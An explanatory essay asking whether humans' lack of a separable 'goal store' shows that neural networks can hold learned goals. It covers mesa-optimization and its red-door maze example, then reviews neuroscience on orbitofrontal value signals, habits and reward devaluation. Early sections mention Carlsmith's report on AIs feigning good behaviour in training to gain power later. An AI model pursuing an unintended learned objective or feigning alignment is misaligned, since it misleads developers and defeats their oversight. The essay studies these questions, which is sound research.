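# Goals in human brains without a separate goal store, and what they imply for attributing goals to neural networks

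## The argument from human brains to neural networks

A woman leaves work early, takes a bus across town and sits down in a concert hall. Anyone who knows her would say that she wanted to hear the concert, and would be right. Goal attribution means explaining or predicting what an agent does by saying that it pursues some outcome. People do this constantly and usually succeed. A goal store would be a single component of her brain whose content one could change from "concert" to "lecture" to redirect her, without changing her knowledge of the city or her skill at catching buses. Neuroscientists have found many regions whose activity varies with what a person wants or plans, but they have not found a goal store.

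Writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, call a separate goal store a "goal slot". People appear not to have one, and some of these writers see that as a precedent. They reason that if a person can have a goal without a goal store, so can a neural network, and that the goal might be one the network acquired in training and its developers never chose.

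### How a network comes to behave as it does

A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. The weights stay fixed while the network is in use, but the numbers the units compute, called activations, change with the input. To find out what information the activations carry, researchers often train a probe, a small separate model that predicts one particular piece of information from them.

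Developers set a neural network's weights by training it, not by writing them by hand. They choose a loss function, a formula that scores how far the network's outputs fall short of what they want, and then run an algorithm called gradient descent. The algorithm calculates which way a tiny change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes, and repeats with new examples. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward for actions, such as reaching the end of a maze, and the algorithm makes the rewarded actions more likely. Developers first train the language models behind chatbots to predict the next fragment of text, then train them further, partly with rewards.

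These methods are called deep learning when the network has many layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes deep learning as using large amounts of computation to help models learn complex relationships and abstract features from very large datasets. Developers choose the score and the examples, but not the procedure the finished network uses to score well, which they usually cannot identify by inspecting the weights.

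### Objectives inside and outside the network

Most of the vocabulary for what that procedure might be comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function, a rule that gives each possibility a score. The objective function must also be "explicitly represented within the system", a condition that matters a great deal for the human case.

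Gradient descent passes the test because it searches through possible weights, and a planning algorithm passes because it searches through possible plans. A bottle cap fails, however reliably it keeps water in the bottle, because its designer did the searching. An ordinary image classifier generally fails too, since training reduced its errors but the classifier itself runs no search.

Training could still produce a network that runs a search of its own, in which case there are two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and its criterion, the loss or reward, the base objective. They call the network a mesa-optimizer (they take *mesa* as the Greek opposite of *meta*) and the objective it uses in its search the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever objective happened to produce good results during training, not one that programmers specified.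 "Mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it.

Their example is a network that learns to navigate mazes. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. A network that searches for routes to doors will earn the same reward in every training maze as one that searches for routes to red things. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the first network heads for a door and the second heads for a red object, which it may reach very competently.

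A third notion, the behavioural objective, is the objective a system appears to be optimizing, judging from its behaviour. Formally, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by working back from the system's actions to the reward that would explain them. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective. For the bottle cap it might be "1 for doing whatever the cap does, 0 for anything else", which is true but useless. A mesa-objective is one the system actually uses internally, so a bottle cap has none.

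To estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer, one has to know what an optimizer looks like on the inside. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the host Daniel Filan objected to Evan Hubinger that a behavioural definition ought to be easier to work with, since gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour. Hubinger agreed about the selection. But two networks can behave identically throughout training, one by searching with an objective and the other by following rules of thumb, and then behave quite differently afterwards. Which of them training produces depends on its inductive biases, its tendency to arrive at some internal structures (simple ones, for instance) rather than others.

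### People as a precedent

Hubinger and colleagues also draw an analogy with human evolution, in which evolution is a base optimizer that selects organisms for genetic fitness and human brains are mesa-optimizers it produced. People do not much care how common their genes become, and some choose to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues explain this by a difference between evolution's objective and "the objective function stored in the human brain". In a footnote, they warn that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny and offer it as an evocative comparison and, to some extent, an existence proof.

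Within months, a 2019 forum post, *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, objected to the word "stored". It points out that most human optimization is implicit, so people, supposedly the prototype of a mesa-optimizer, don't meet the definition. In the discussion below it, the post's author predicts that extracting any coherent reward function from a human brain will be very difficult. One response is to relax the definition, as *Mesa-Optimizers vs “Steered Optimizers”* does expressly to include people. It counts anything that at least sometimes plans ahead in pursuit of a goal as an optimizer, even if its goals are inconsistent and vary with context.

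The precedent goes one step further and turns the awkward fact about people into a premise:

1. People have no goal store.
2. People have goals all the same, and it is true to say so.
3. So having a goal does not require a goal store.
4. So a neural network without a goal store may have a goal.

Step 3 works by counterexample. A single agent with a goal and no goal store refutes the rule that every agent with a goal has one. Step 4 applies this to networks. Someone attached to the rule could instead accept premise 1 and conclude that people do not, strictly speaking, have goals. Premise 2 blocks that conclusion, so the argument depends on it as much as on the neuroscience in premise 1. To block it, premise 2 has to mean more than that goal talk is a convenient way of speaking. Alignment writers disagree on this point. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for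 AI doom*, hold that goal talk merely categorizes patterns of behaviour.

Step 4 supports only the weak conclusion that the lack of a goal store does not refute the claim that a network has a goal. This answers one objection, but it would hold even if no network had any goals. The strong conclusion, that trained networks do have mesa-objectives, requires evidence about networks or some reason to expect training to produce goals in them.

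Hubinger and colleagues offer a reason of this kind, with a small model behind it. Suppose a network will face $N$ sorts of situation, each of which calls for a different policy. Training has a budget of $P$ bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of candidates still in play. Producing a network that can do $x$ bits of searching by itself, on the spot, costs $f(x)$ of that budget. The rest, $P - f(x)$, goes into ready-made responses, and these have to be shared out among all $N$ situations, whereas the network can direct its own search entirely at the situation before it. The optimization that reaches each situation is therefore

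$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

If the budget that search uses rises smoothly and ever more steeply, this total is greatest when one more bit of search uses $N$ bits of budget. For example, if $f(x) = x^2$, the best $x$ is $N/2$, which is 5 bits for 10 sorts of situation and 50 bits for 100, as long as the budget covers it. More varied environments thus favour networks that search. The paper presents this as a toy model with many questionable simplifications. The model addresses whether a network will search and leaves open what it will search for.

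*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that a system that completes long and difficult projects has to keep turning back towards its target whatever gets in the way. The post calls this "wanting" in a behaviourist sense, which makes no claim about the AI's internal states. It expects such wanting in any AI that becomes good at these projects, though the AI may want something other than what its training rewarded. It cites human wants as support, but treats the details of how the brain implements them as unlikely to recur in machines.

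As that disclaimer shows, "mesa-objective" is used in two senses. Under the 2019 definition, a mesa-objective is explicitly represented, so behaviour alone, however persistent, cannot establish one. Many writers use the term more loosely, for any goal a network has that differs from its training objective. In either sense, the strong conclusion is contested for present systems. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses at what drives animals in most situations, but researchers still disagree about which drives language models have, if any.

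### Three claims about the concert-goer

"She has the goal of hearing the concert" can mean at least three things, and a writer who argues from people to neural networks may be using any of these meanings.

The predictive claim is that treating her as pursuing the concert predicts her behaviour, including in situations she has never met. If the bus breaks down, her friends expect her to hail a taxi or walk, which they could not have learned from a record of her past journeys. The claim does not cover what goes on in her head. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, give the example of a thermostat, which people describe as "trying" to keep a room at a certain temperature whether or not anything inside it reflects such an intention. Carlsmith (2023) writes in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might feign good behaviour in training to gain power later,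 that most discussion of alignment assumes the predictive claim will hold for certain advanced AIs.

The causal claim is that internal states about the concert cause her to travel, so her behaviour changes if she no longer values the concert or the journey no longer leads to it. She gets off the bus if she learns that the soloist is ill and a player she dislikes will stand in, and she changes buses if the concert has moved to another hall. A man who has ridden the same bus to the same hall every Thursday for twenty years might ride it again even when he knows the hall is shut. On ordinary Thursdays the predictive claim works as well for him as for her, but his trip is caused by the familiar cue. Neuroscientists make the same distinction when they call an action goal-directed only if it depends on the current value of its outcome. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems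 Are Related* notes that an experimenter can lower that value by feeding an animal a food until it is full.

The location claim is that some separable part of her holds the goal, and that editing this part would redirect her. If its content were changed to "lecture", she would set off for the lecture hall with the same mental map of the city and the same knack for making connections. Carlsmith describes the corresponding picture of an AI as a "goal slot" joined to a "goal-pursuing engine", and contrasts it with a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires in which goals and abilities are hard to separate. He suspects that people lie somewhere in between. They can reason their way through an unfamiliar task, but they also reach for a cookie without having decided to. He adds that this messiness is compatible with the usual worries about AI seeking power, and gives humans as his example.

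One can accept the predictive and causal claims about the concert-goer and reject the location claim. States about the concert might be spread across her brain, entangled with her memories of the composer and her sense of how late it is, and still guide her. A mesa-objective in the strict sense has to be explicit and in use, which is more than the predictive claim requires, but it does not have to sit in one part that an engineer could swap out. Premise 2 can rest on either the predictive claim or the causal one, and the conclusion about networks can be no stronger than the claim about humans it is based on.

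### Where a goal store might be

For people, the location claim needs a location. A few brain regions come up again and again in research on value and motivation:

- The orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, is the leading candidate for where the brain computes the value of options.
- The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the midline at the front of the brain, has a part in selecting goals and committing to them, according to *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, which counts the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex as belonging to it.
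- The striatum, deep in the brain, receives signals from the cortex and the chemical messenger dopamine from the midbrain. *Bad habits–good goals?* describes a proposed shift of control within its upper (dorsal) half, from the inner to the outer side, as actions become habits.
- The nucleus accumbens belongs to the lower (ventral) striatum, and its activity can predict how strongly a reward motivates, as *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* reports.
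- The amygdala, in the temporal lobe, helps to link sights and sounds with the rewards or punishments that follow them.
- The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, takes part in learning which action brings which outcome.
- The insula, folded in beneath the side of the cortex, is active when people anticipate rewards, value them and work for them.
- The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, adjusts drives such as hunger to the state of the body, partly through hormones.

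The idea of a local reward centre dates from a stimulation experiment in 1954. According to *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention*, researchers have since implicated a vast network of structures in reward. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* proposes a more orderly arrangement, in which one part of the brain learns from experience and another, mostly hardwired, sets the goals and reward signals for that learning. The hardwired part could explain why people come to like music at all, but it is less obvious that it would store the goal of hearing tonight's concert.

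The orbitofrontal cortex is a better candidate for that. *Foundations of human spatial problem solving* compared human brain activity with a computer model that has a separate layer for the current goal, and found that activity patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex matched that layer. Premise 1, that people have no goal store, is therefore less secure than it sounds. The match is evidence that the region carries information about the goal, but showing that the goal is stored there would also require evidence that altering the activity would send the person somewhere else and leave everything else intact.

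## Where the brain computes what things are worth

The best evidence for a brain region dedicated to value comes from monkeys choosing between fruit juices. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reviews a 2006 experiment in which monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts while researchers recorded from single neurons in the central orbitofrontal cortex. Suppose a monkey chooses grape juice over apple juice when offered one drop of each, but switches if offered enough apple. If it picks one drop of grape about as often as three drops of apple, then a drop of grape is worth three drops of apple to that monkey in that session.

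To estimate this exchange rate, Shi (2021), in *Causal Function and Bias Correlation of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in Economic Choices*, a doctoral thesis from Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory, fits a curve to each session's choices. When $q_A$ drops of juice A and $q_B$ drops of juice B are on offer, the probability that the monkey takes B is

$$P(B) = \Phi\left(a_0 + a_1 \log\frac{q_B}{q_A}\right),$$

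where $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve (the cumulative normal distribution) that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. The monkey is therefore indifferent when $q_B/q_A = \exp(-a_0/a_1)$, and this ratio is the relative value of the two juices. The parameter $a_1$ measures consistency. A large $a_1$ makes the curve steep, which means that the monkey nearly always makes the same choice when it faces the same offer.

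The 2006 recordings revealed three groups of neurons. Offer value cells fired according to the value of one of the two juices offered, chosen value cells according to the value of the juice the monkey chose, and chosen juice cells according to which juice it chose. Their firing did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or right of the screen, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it. Together, these cells encode the inputs a decision would need, which are the values of the offers, and its output, the chosen juice. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai conclude that the primary function of the orbitofrontal cortex is to compute the identity and subjective value of goods.

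In later experiments, neurons in the region also responded to the probability of a reward, the delay before it and the effort it required. In one study, male macaques gave up some juice to look at images of females, and the neurons' activity reflected the value implied by that trade. These findings support the common-currency hypothesis, which holds that the brain compares different goods by converting them to a single internal scale. The signals also change with appetite. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, found that the signals for a reward fell as a monkey consumed it and came to prefer it less.

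An offer value cell isn't permanently tied to one juice. Shi describes an experiment in which monkeys chose between juices A and B in one block of trials and between C and D in another. The offer value cells kept their role across blocks, but a cell that had tracked the value of A might now track the value of C.

### Changing choices with an electric current

Activity that rises and falls with value might be a side effect of choosing. To find out whether it influences the choice, Shi, Sébastien Ballesta and two colleagues passed small currents through the orbitofrontal cortex of three monkeys. They couldn't stimulate only the cells for one juice and see whether the monkey took that juice more often, because the cells for different juices lie side by side and the current reaches all of them.

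The team got round the problem by using a property called range adaptation. An offer value cell uses roughly the same span of firing rates whether a juice's value varies a little or a lot within a session, so each extra unit of value adds less firing when the range is wide. Let $\Delta V_A$ and $\Delta V_B$ be the ranges of value for the two juices. A current that adds the same amount of firing to both groups of cells is then equivalent to raising the values of the juices by

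$$\delta V_A = c\,\Delta V_A \quad\text{and}\quad \delta V_B = c\,\Delta V_B,$$

where $c$ is the added firing as a fraction of the cells' span. If A's value ranges over 10 units, B's ranges over 4, and $c$ is one tenth, the current adds 1 unit to A and 0.4 to B. The monkey should therefore lean towards A, the juice with the wider range.

In the experiment, two of the monkeys saw both offers on a screen for one second and then chose with an eye movement. On about half the trials, the team applied a 50-microampere current while the offers were visible. Choices shifted towards the juice with the wider range, and the shift tended to be larger when the ranges differed more. The correlation across sessions was 0.53 in one monkey and 0.29 in the other, so differences in range account for about 28% and 8% of the variation in the shift. The effect is modest, but the team had predicted its direction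 from how the cells respond to value, and there would be no reason to expect a shift if the activity were only a side effect of choosing.

In another version of the task, the monkeys saw the two offers one after the other, for half a second each, and the currents were at least 100 microamperes. In 29 sessions the current flowed during the first offer, and the monkeys' choices shifted towards the second. In 25 sessions it flowed during the second offer, and choices shifted towards the first and became more variable. Shi interprets this to mean that a strong current disrupts the valuation of whichever offer is on the screen, and that during the second offer, when the monkey can first compare the two, it also disrupts the comparison.

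One might conclude that weak currents add value and strong ones add noise, but the pattern is less simple. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, ran 91 more sessions with only 5 to 15 microamperes. These very weak currents did not change the relative value of the juices, yet they made choices more variable when they flowed during the second offer. The effects at each level were:

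| Current (microamperes) | Shift to the juice with the wider range | Shift to the offer shown without current | More variable choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 | No | No clear shift | Yes, if during the second offer |
| 25 | Weak | Little or none | No |
| 50 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 or more | No | Yes, the largest | Yes, if during the second offer |

Ballesta and colleagues suspect that the weakest currents mainly excite inhibitory neurons and so upset a balance between excitation and inhibition that the comparison depends on. They cannot rule out that neurons in other regions also help compare the offers.

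The stimulation results are much better evidence than recordings alone that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex affects which juice a monkey takes. The effect also fits the idea that the cells carry the value of each offer. Showing that the monkey's goals are stored there would take more evidence, because editing a goal store would give the monkey something different to pursue. The current only changed how the monkey weighed two juices that were already on the screen.

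### Losing the orbitofrontal cortex

Monkeys with damage to the central orbitofrontal cortex still want food, but they lose the ability to adjust their choices to a food's present worth. After they have eaten their fill of one food, they go on choosing it more than healthy monkeys do. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that damage to the amygdala also impairs choices based on value, whereas damage to the hippocampus or to several neighbouring parts of the prefrontal cortex does not. Monkeys with central orbitofrontal damage keep their basic food preferences, and they can still learn to tell stimuli apart and hold information in working memory. If the orbitofrontal cortex held an animal's goals, an animal without it should have trouble pursuing anything.

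Mice behave similarly. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) used light to switch off the lateral orbital area, which they treat as the mouse counterpart of the monkey region. The relative value of two juices then changed erratically, and choices became more variable. Ballesta and colleagues add that these mice fell back on routines, such as repeating the previous choice or always licking on the same side. The mice still licked for juice but were bad at choosing between the two.

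Kuwabara and colleagues acknowledge that earlier results from rodents conflicted. Gardner and colleagues reported in 2018 that inactivating the medial orbitofrontal cortex in rats left economic choice intact. This counts against a value centre in the medial part but is compatible with one in the central part, where monkeys' juice cells are. It is harder to reconcile with the human evidence, because brain imaging often places human value signals nearer the midline than recordings from monkeys do. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai call this discrepancy puzzling. They mention several possible causes, including imperfect correspondence between human and monkey anatomy and weak or distorted scanner signals from the central part.

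Researchers have tested whether people with brain damage have consistent preferences. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to a cherry should prefer the apple to the cherry. If they choose the cherry instead, no fixed values for the three fruits can explain their choices, since the apple would have to be worth both more and less than the cherry. Extending earlier work by Fellows and Farah, Camille and colleagues had patients with orbitofrontal damage and matched healthy people choose between combinations of foods, and found such inconsistencies significantly more often in the patients. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai infer that the damage disrupts the ability to compute or compare values. The patients' lesions were typically large, so the result cannot be attributed to one part of the region. The patients' choices became less orderly, as the monkeys' and mice's did, but the patients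 did not lose all interest in food.

### What else the neurons might be tracking

Most of this work comes from Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory or is reviewed by its members, and other neuroscientists read the recordings differently. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may not compute economic values by default, in that region or anywhere else. They define value as a single number for the worth of an item or outcome. It must be in a common currency, so that it can apply to food, water or free time, and cardinal, so that an option has a value of its own and not just a place in a ranking. They accept that people can work out such numbers when they need to, but doubt that people usually choose this way.

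Choices alone cannot show whether the brain computes value. Hayden and Niv cite the economist Milton Friedman's comparison with a skilled billiards player, who makes shots as if he had mastered geometry, though he need not have. Most economists are content to say that people choose as if they computed value, which is the predictive claim applied to value. Researchers who look for value in the brain are making the causal claim, so they need a different kind of evidence.

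Recordings supply less of that evidence than they seem to. Experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choices will correlate with value. A monkey may pay more attention to the juice it prefers, plan the eye movement towards it sooner and respond with more vigour. A neuron that tracked any of these would look like a value neuron. A neuron that tracked the identity of the juice might too. If an experiment uses three juices and neurons respond differently to each, some neurons will by chance respond most to the best juice and least to the worst, and others the other way round. Both patterns occur in the orbitofrontal cortex, where most neurons show no relationship to value. Hayden and Niv cite a study that measured responses to identity and value separately and found that orbitofrontal activity followed identity.

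The two camps also disagree about whether the signals are cardinal. In recordings published in 1999, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv take this as a sign of relative preference. If the activity already depends on how the two rewards compare, it is a result of the comparison and cannot be its input. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai attribute the 1999 result to range adaptation. They point to a later experiment in which monkeys chose among three juices, two at a time, with all the pairings mixed together. The neurons for a given juice responded the same way whatever the alternative was. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that some studies find such stable responses but think most do not.

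One proposed test of whether neurons encode value on a cardinal scale is to present two stimuli that each promise 0.1 ml of juice. If the scale is cardinal, the two together should produce about the same response as a single different stimulus that promises 0.2 ml. The combination has to be new to the animal, or the neurons could have learned to recognize it. Apparently, nobody had run this test when it was proposed. The response should also stay the same when an experimenter changes a preference for an item without changing what the item is worth, for instance by directing more attention to the item. Existing research suggests that orbitofrontal activity changes along with the preference.

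The stimulation experiments partly answer this criticism. A current that only drew attention or primed an eye movement would probably not favour the juice with the wider range of values. But the experiments do not show that the scale is cardinal, because a code for relative preference that adapted to the range in the same way might have produced the same shift.

### Choosing without computing values

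Hayden and Niv also need to explain how an animal could choose well without values. People often use shortcuts. Someone looking for a flat can compare prices first and consider size only if the prices are close, without giving each flat an overall score. In laboratory studies where people can decide which information to look at, they tend to compare options one attribute at a time.

For choices learned from experience, Hayden and Niv favour direct learning of action policies, in which the learner acquires tendencies to act rather than estimates of what each action is worth. Their main example is the actor-critic algorithm. Its critic estimates how much reward to expect in the present situation, averaged over the actions the learner might take. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action that turns out better than this estimate, and less likely to repeat one that turns out worse. Suppose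 four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. After training, the actor's weights might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. A learner with these weights always takes the third action. No policy earns more juice, but the weights don't show that the fourth action is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

Such a learner should make characteristic mistakes, and in one experiment people did. They learned which of two options brought rewards more often and, separately, which of two others brought punishments less often. When they then had to choose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one. Apparently they had learned to pick that option in its own pair and to avoid the other in its pair, but had not learned what either was worth.

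This result is about options that people learned by trial and error. In the juice experiments, the amounts are shown on the screen and change from trial to trial, so a policy could succeed only by taking both amounts into account. A group of neurons that did so might be hard to distinguish from one that computes values, which may be part of why the dispute has lasted.

The actor-critic algorithm belongs to the family of reinforcement learning methods that developers also use to train neural networks. Assuming that the trained actor pursues juice would predict its behaviour well in familiar situations, even though nothing in the actor represents how much the juice is worth. Attributing a goal to such an agent could therefore predict its behaviour without identifying what causes it.

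### Reward and movement across the mouse brain

Researchers usually record from brain regions where they already expect to find something. To avoid this, the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of neuroscience groups, recorded from almost everywhere in the mouse brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) pooled data from 139 mice that did the same task in 12 laboratories. The recordings covered 279 brain areas and yielded 621,733 units, each a signal from one neuron or from several that the software could not separate. Of these, 75,708 passed strict tests for being single neurons.

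In each trial a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, sometimes very faintly, and the mouse had to bring it to the centre by turning a wheel with its front paws. A correct turn earned water, and an error brought a burst of noise and a two-second wait. The mice were right on about 81% of trials.

For each of 201 regions with enough well-isolated neurons, the consortium trained a simple statistical model to infer what had happened in the trial from the neurons' activity. This is the same method as training a probe on a neural network. Because some features of a trial predict others (the side of the pattern, for example, usually predicts which way the mouse will turn), the consortium also tested single neurons for each feature while holding the others constant. The table gives the number of regions in which each test found a signal.

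| Feature of the trial | Trained model | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the pattern | 40 | 19 |
| Direction of the coming turn | 172 | 120 |
| Reward or error | 198 | 193 |
| Speed of the wheel | 163 | Not tested |

Signals about what the mouse saw were confined to fairly few brain areas, while signals about its movements and their results were nearly everywhere. Signals about the coming turn were present in the tenth of a second before the mouse moved the wheel. Angelaki and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of brain systems serves a given behaviour.

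The figure for reward is hard to interpret because mice lick when they get water. The responses to reward contained a rhythm of about ten cycles per second that was closely related to licking, and the consortium thinks movement probably accounts for more of the activity than reward does. Recording from mice that make the same licking movements for water they no longer want could separate the two, but the map contains no such data. The map also shows only correlations. Other studies have found that silencing regions with strong signals about a decision sometimes has little effect on behaviour, so a signal present in 172 regions may influence behaviour through far fewer of them.

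There is a more basic reason the map cannot show whether mice have a goal store. The consortium's methods find activity that differs between kinds of trial, such as left or right, rewarded or not. In the task, the mice had the same goal on every trial, which was to get water. If a region held that goal throughout the session, its activity might not have differed between trials, and these comparisons would then have missed it. The task was also simple and the animals were mice, so the results may not extend to human plans.

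### Value signals, outcomes and stored goals

The concert-goer could have stayed at home, and at some point activity in her brain may have reflected how much the concert was worth to her compared with an evening on the sofa. That activity would be a value signal. It would represent only an amount, which could be the same for a lecture or a good dinner. A representation of an outcome specifies a particular event, such as this soloist playing in this hall. She can have one without pursuing anything, as when she remembers last year's concert. A stored goal would be a representation that also marked the concert as the thing to bring about and kept directing her actions until she arrived or gave up.

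*Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* lists a dozen studies that found neurons representing the values of offered or chosen goods, in numerous brain regions. At least some of these regions have specialized roles. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* compares the orbitofrontal cortex with the upper part of the anterior cingulate cortex in the same monkeys doing the same task. A similar share of neurons in each region responded to the task, but only the orbitofrontal cortex represented the value of each offer, and only the cingulate region represented the eye movement the monkey used to choose. It is unclear where the brain first computes the value of an offer. Some psychologists hold that people construct their preferences at the moment of choice, in which case there may be no stored value to look up.

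Representations of the outcome also occur in more than one region, although fewer studies bear on the question. Chosen juice cells in the orbitofrontal cortex represent which juice the monkey will get. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* (2024) found neurons in the monkey's taste cortex, a part of the insula, that represent the flavour, quantity and subjective value of the chosen juice, with distinct groups of neurons for each. In people, orbitofrontal activity matched the goal layer of a computer model during spatial problem solving. Nobody has mapped how widely the brain represents outcomes less immediate than a drink.

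None of these experiments was designed to find a stored goal. A juice trial lasts about four seconds from the first fixation to the reward, and the next trial brings a new pair of offers, whereas the concert-goer has to keep her goal through an hour of bus rides, during most of which she makes no choices. Chosen juice cells are the closest thing in the recordings to a store with replaceable content, because they keep their role while the juice they stand for changes from one block of trials to the next. It is unknown whether a monkey would choose a different juice if an experimenter altered only those cells, since an electrode cannot single them out from their neighbours.

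The evidence therefore doesn't fully support the premise that people have no goal store. The brain region that is the strongest candidate seems to help animals weigh their options, and they still seek food and drink without it, so it is unlikely to be a general store of goals. But these findings don't settle whether a more specific goal, such as getting to tonight's concert, is stored in its own place in the brain while it lasts.

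## Habits and goal-directed actions

Researchers can test whether an action depends on a goal without knowing where in the brain the goal is. They let an animal learn an action that earns a reward, then either make the animal want the reward less or stop the action from producing it. If the animal was acting for the sake of the reward, it should now act less.

The test grew out of an old dispute about why a hungry rat presses a lever that delivers food. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2020) traces the dispute to the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Edward Tolman. Thorndike held that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, so the rat comes to press whenever it meets the lever. On his account, the food strengthens this link, but the rat does not learn that pressing brings food. Tolman held that the rat does learn this, and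 presses because it wants food. On both accounts a trained, hungry rat will press, so watching it press cannot show which is correct.

### Taking away the worth of the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used an outcome devaluation test with three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind, which came whatever they did.
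2. The experimenters gave one group of rats an aversion to the food from the lever, and a control group an aversion to the free food. A common way to do this is to let a rat eat the food and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it feel ill.
3. The rats could press the lever again, but no food came.

The rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the control rats. This happened both in the experiment where the two foods came on separate days and in the one where they alternated within each session.

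The control rats had also developed an aversion to a food, and later tests confirmed that it was about as strong. The difference in pressing therefore depended on which food had become repulsive, not on illness in general. Withholding food in the third stage was just as important, because otherwise the rats could have learned by trial and error that pressing now brought something nasty. Without food, they had to combine two things they had learned on separate occasions: that the lever produced this food, and that this food was now bad. Thorndike's account does not allow for this, since the illness never followed a press.

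Experimenters later found that the result depends on practice. Drummond and Niv contrast short training (for example, four daily sessions) with extensive training (about fifteen). After short training, rats press the lever much less once the food has lost its value. After extensive training with one lever and one food, they tend to keep pressing. Pressing starts out goal-directed and can become a habit, so Tolman's and Thorndike's accounts both describe some of what rats do.

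### Breaking the link between action and reward

Contingency degradation leaves the reward as desirable as ever and changes whether the action makes any difference to getting it. Psychologists measure that difference as

$$\Delta P = P(\text{reward} \mid \text{action}) - P(\text{reward} \mid \text{no action}).$$

Suppose a rat has a 10% chance of a pellet in any second in which it presses, and no chance otherwise, so $\Delta P = 0.1$. The experimenter then adds free pellets until the chance is also 10% in seconds without a press. Now $\Delta P = 0$ and pressing no longer makes a pellet more likely, although food follows a press as often as before. If reward only strengthened the response it followed, the rat would have no reason to stop.

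The following numbers, in presses per minute, are invented to show how the two tests fit together. Six groups of rats receive either short or extensive training, and each group then has a brief test without food.

| What changed before the test | Short training | Extensive training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| The pellets became repulsive | 6 | 19 |
| The pellets came as often without pressing | 7 | 18 |

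After short training, pressing falls by 70% when the pellets lose their value and by 65% when pressing no longer affects whether pellets arrive. After extensive training, it falls by 5% and 10% respectively. The top row alone is not enough to distinguish a goal-directed rat from a habitual one.

Outcome devaluation changes a rat's desire for pellets but not its belief that pressing the lever brings them, while contingency degradation changes the belief but not the desire. A rat needs both states to pass either test. If it had never learned what the lever did, it would have no reason to press less when pellets became repulsive, and if it were indifferent to pellets, it would have no reason to press less when pressing stopped producing them. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) lists two conditions for passing a devaluation test: the agent knows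 the link between action and outcome, and it can evaluate the outcome in light of its current needs. "Belief" and "desire" here mean internal states that play these roles, and a rat can have them without being able to reflect on them.

One of the two states can be lost without the other. Damage to hippocampal structures in rats has abolished sensitivity to contingency degradation while sparing sensitivity to devaluation, according to *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025). An animal can therefore pass one test and fail the other, so the strongest case for calling an action goal-directed comes from running both.

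### Calculated values and stored values

An animal may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. An influential explanation is that goal-directed actions and habits rely on two ways of estimating the same quantity, the reward an action will eventually bring. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$, written $Q(s,a)$.

One way to estimate it is to calculate it from a model of the world. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, divide such a model into three parts: transitions (which situation follows when the animal does something), outcomes (which food is there) and utilities (how much the animal wants that food at the moment). Devaluation changes a utility, and contingency degradation changes the transitions. The calculation itself appears in Daw, Niv and Dayan, in *Uncertainty-based competition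 between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, also from 2005:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that taking action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$, and $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the value of the best action available in $s'$. The chain ends at a final situation, whose value is its reward, $R(s)$.

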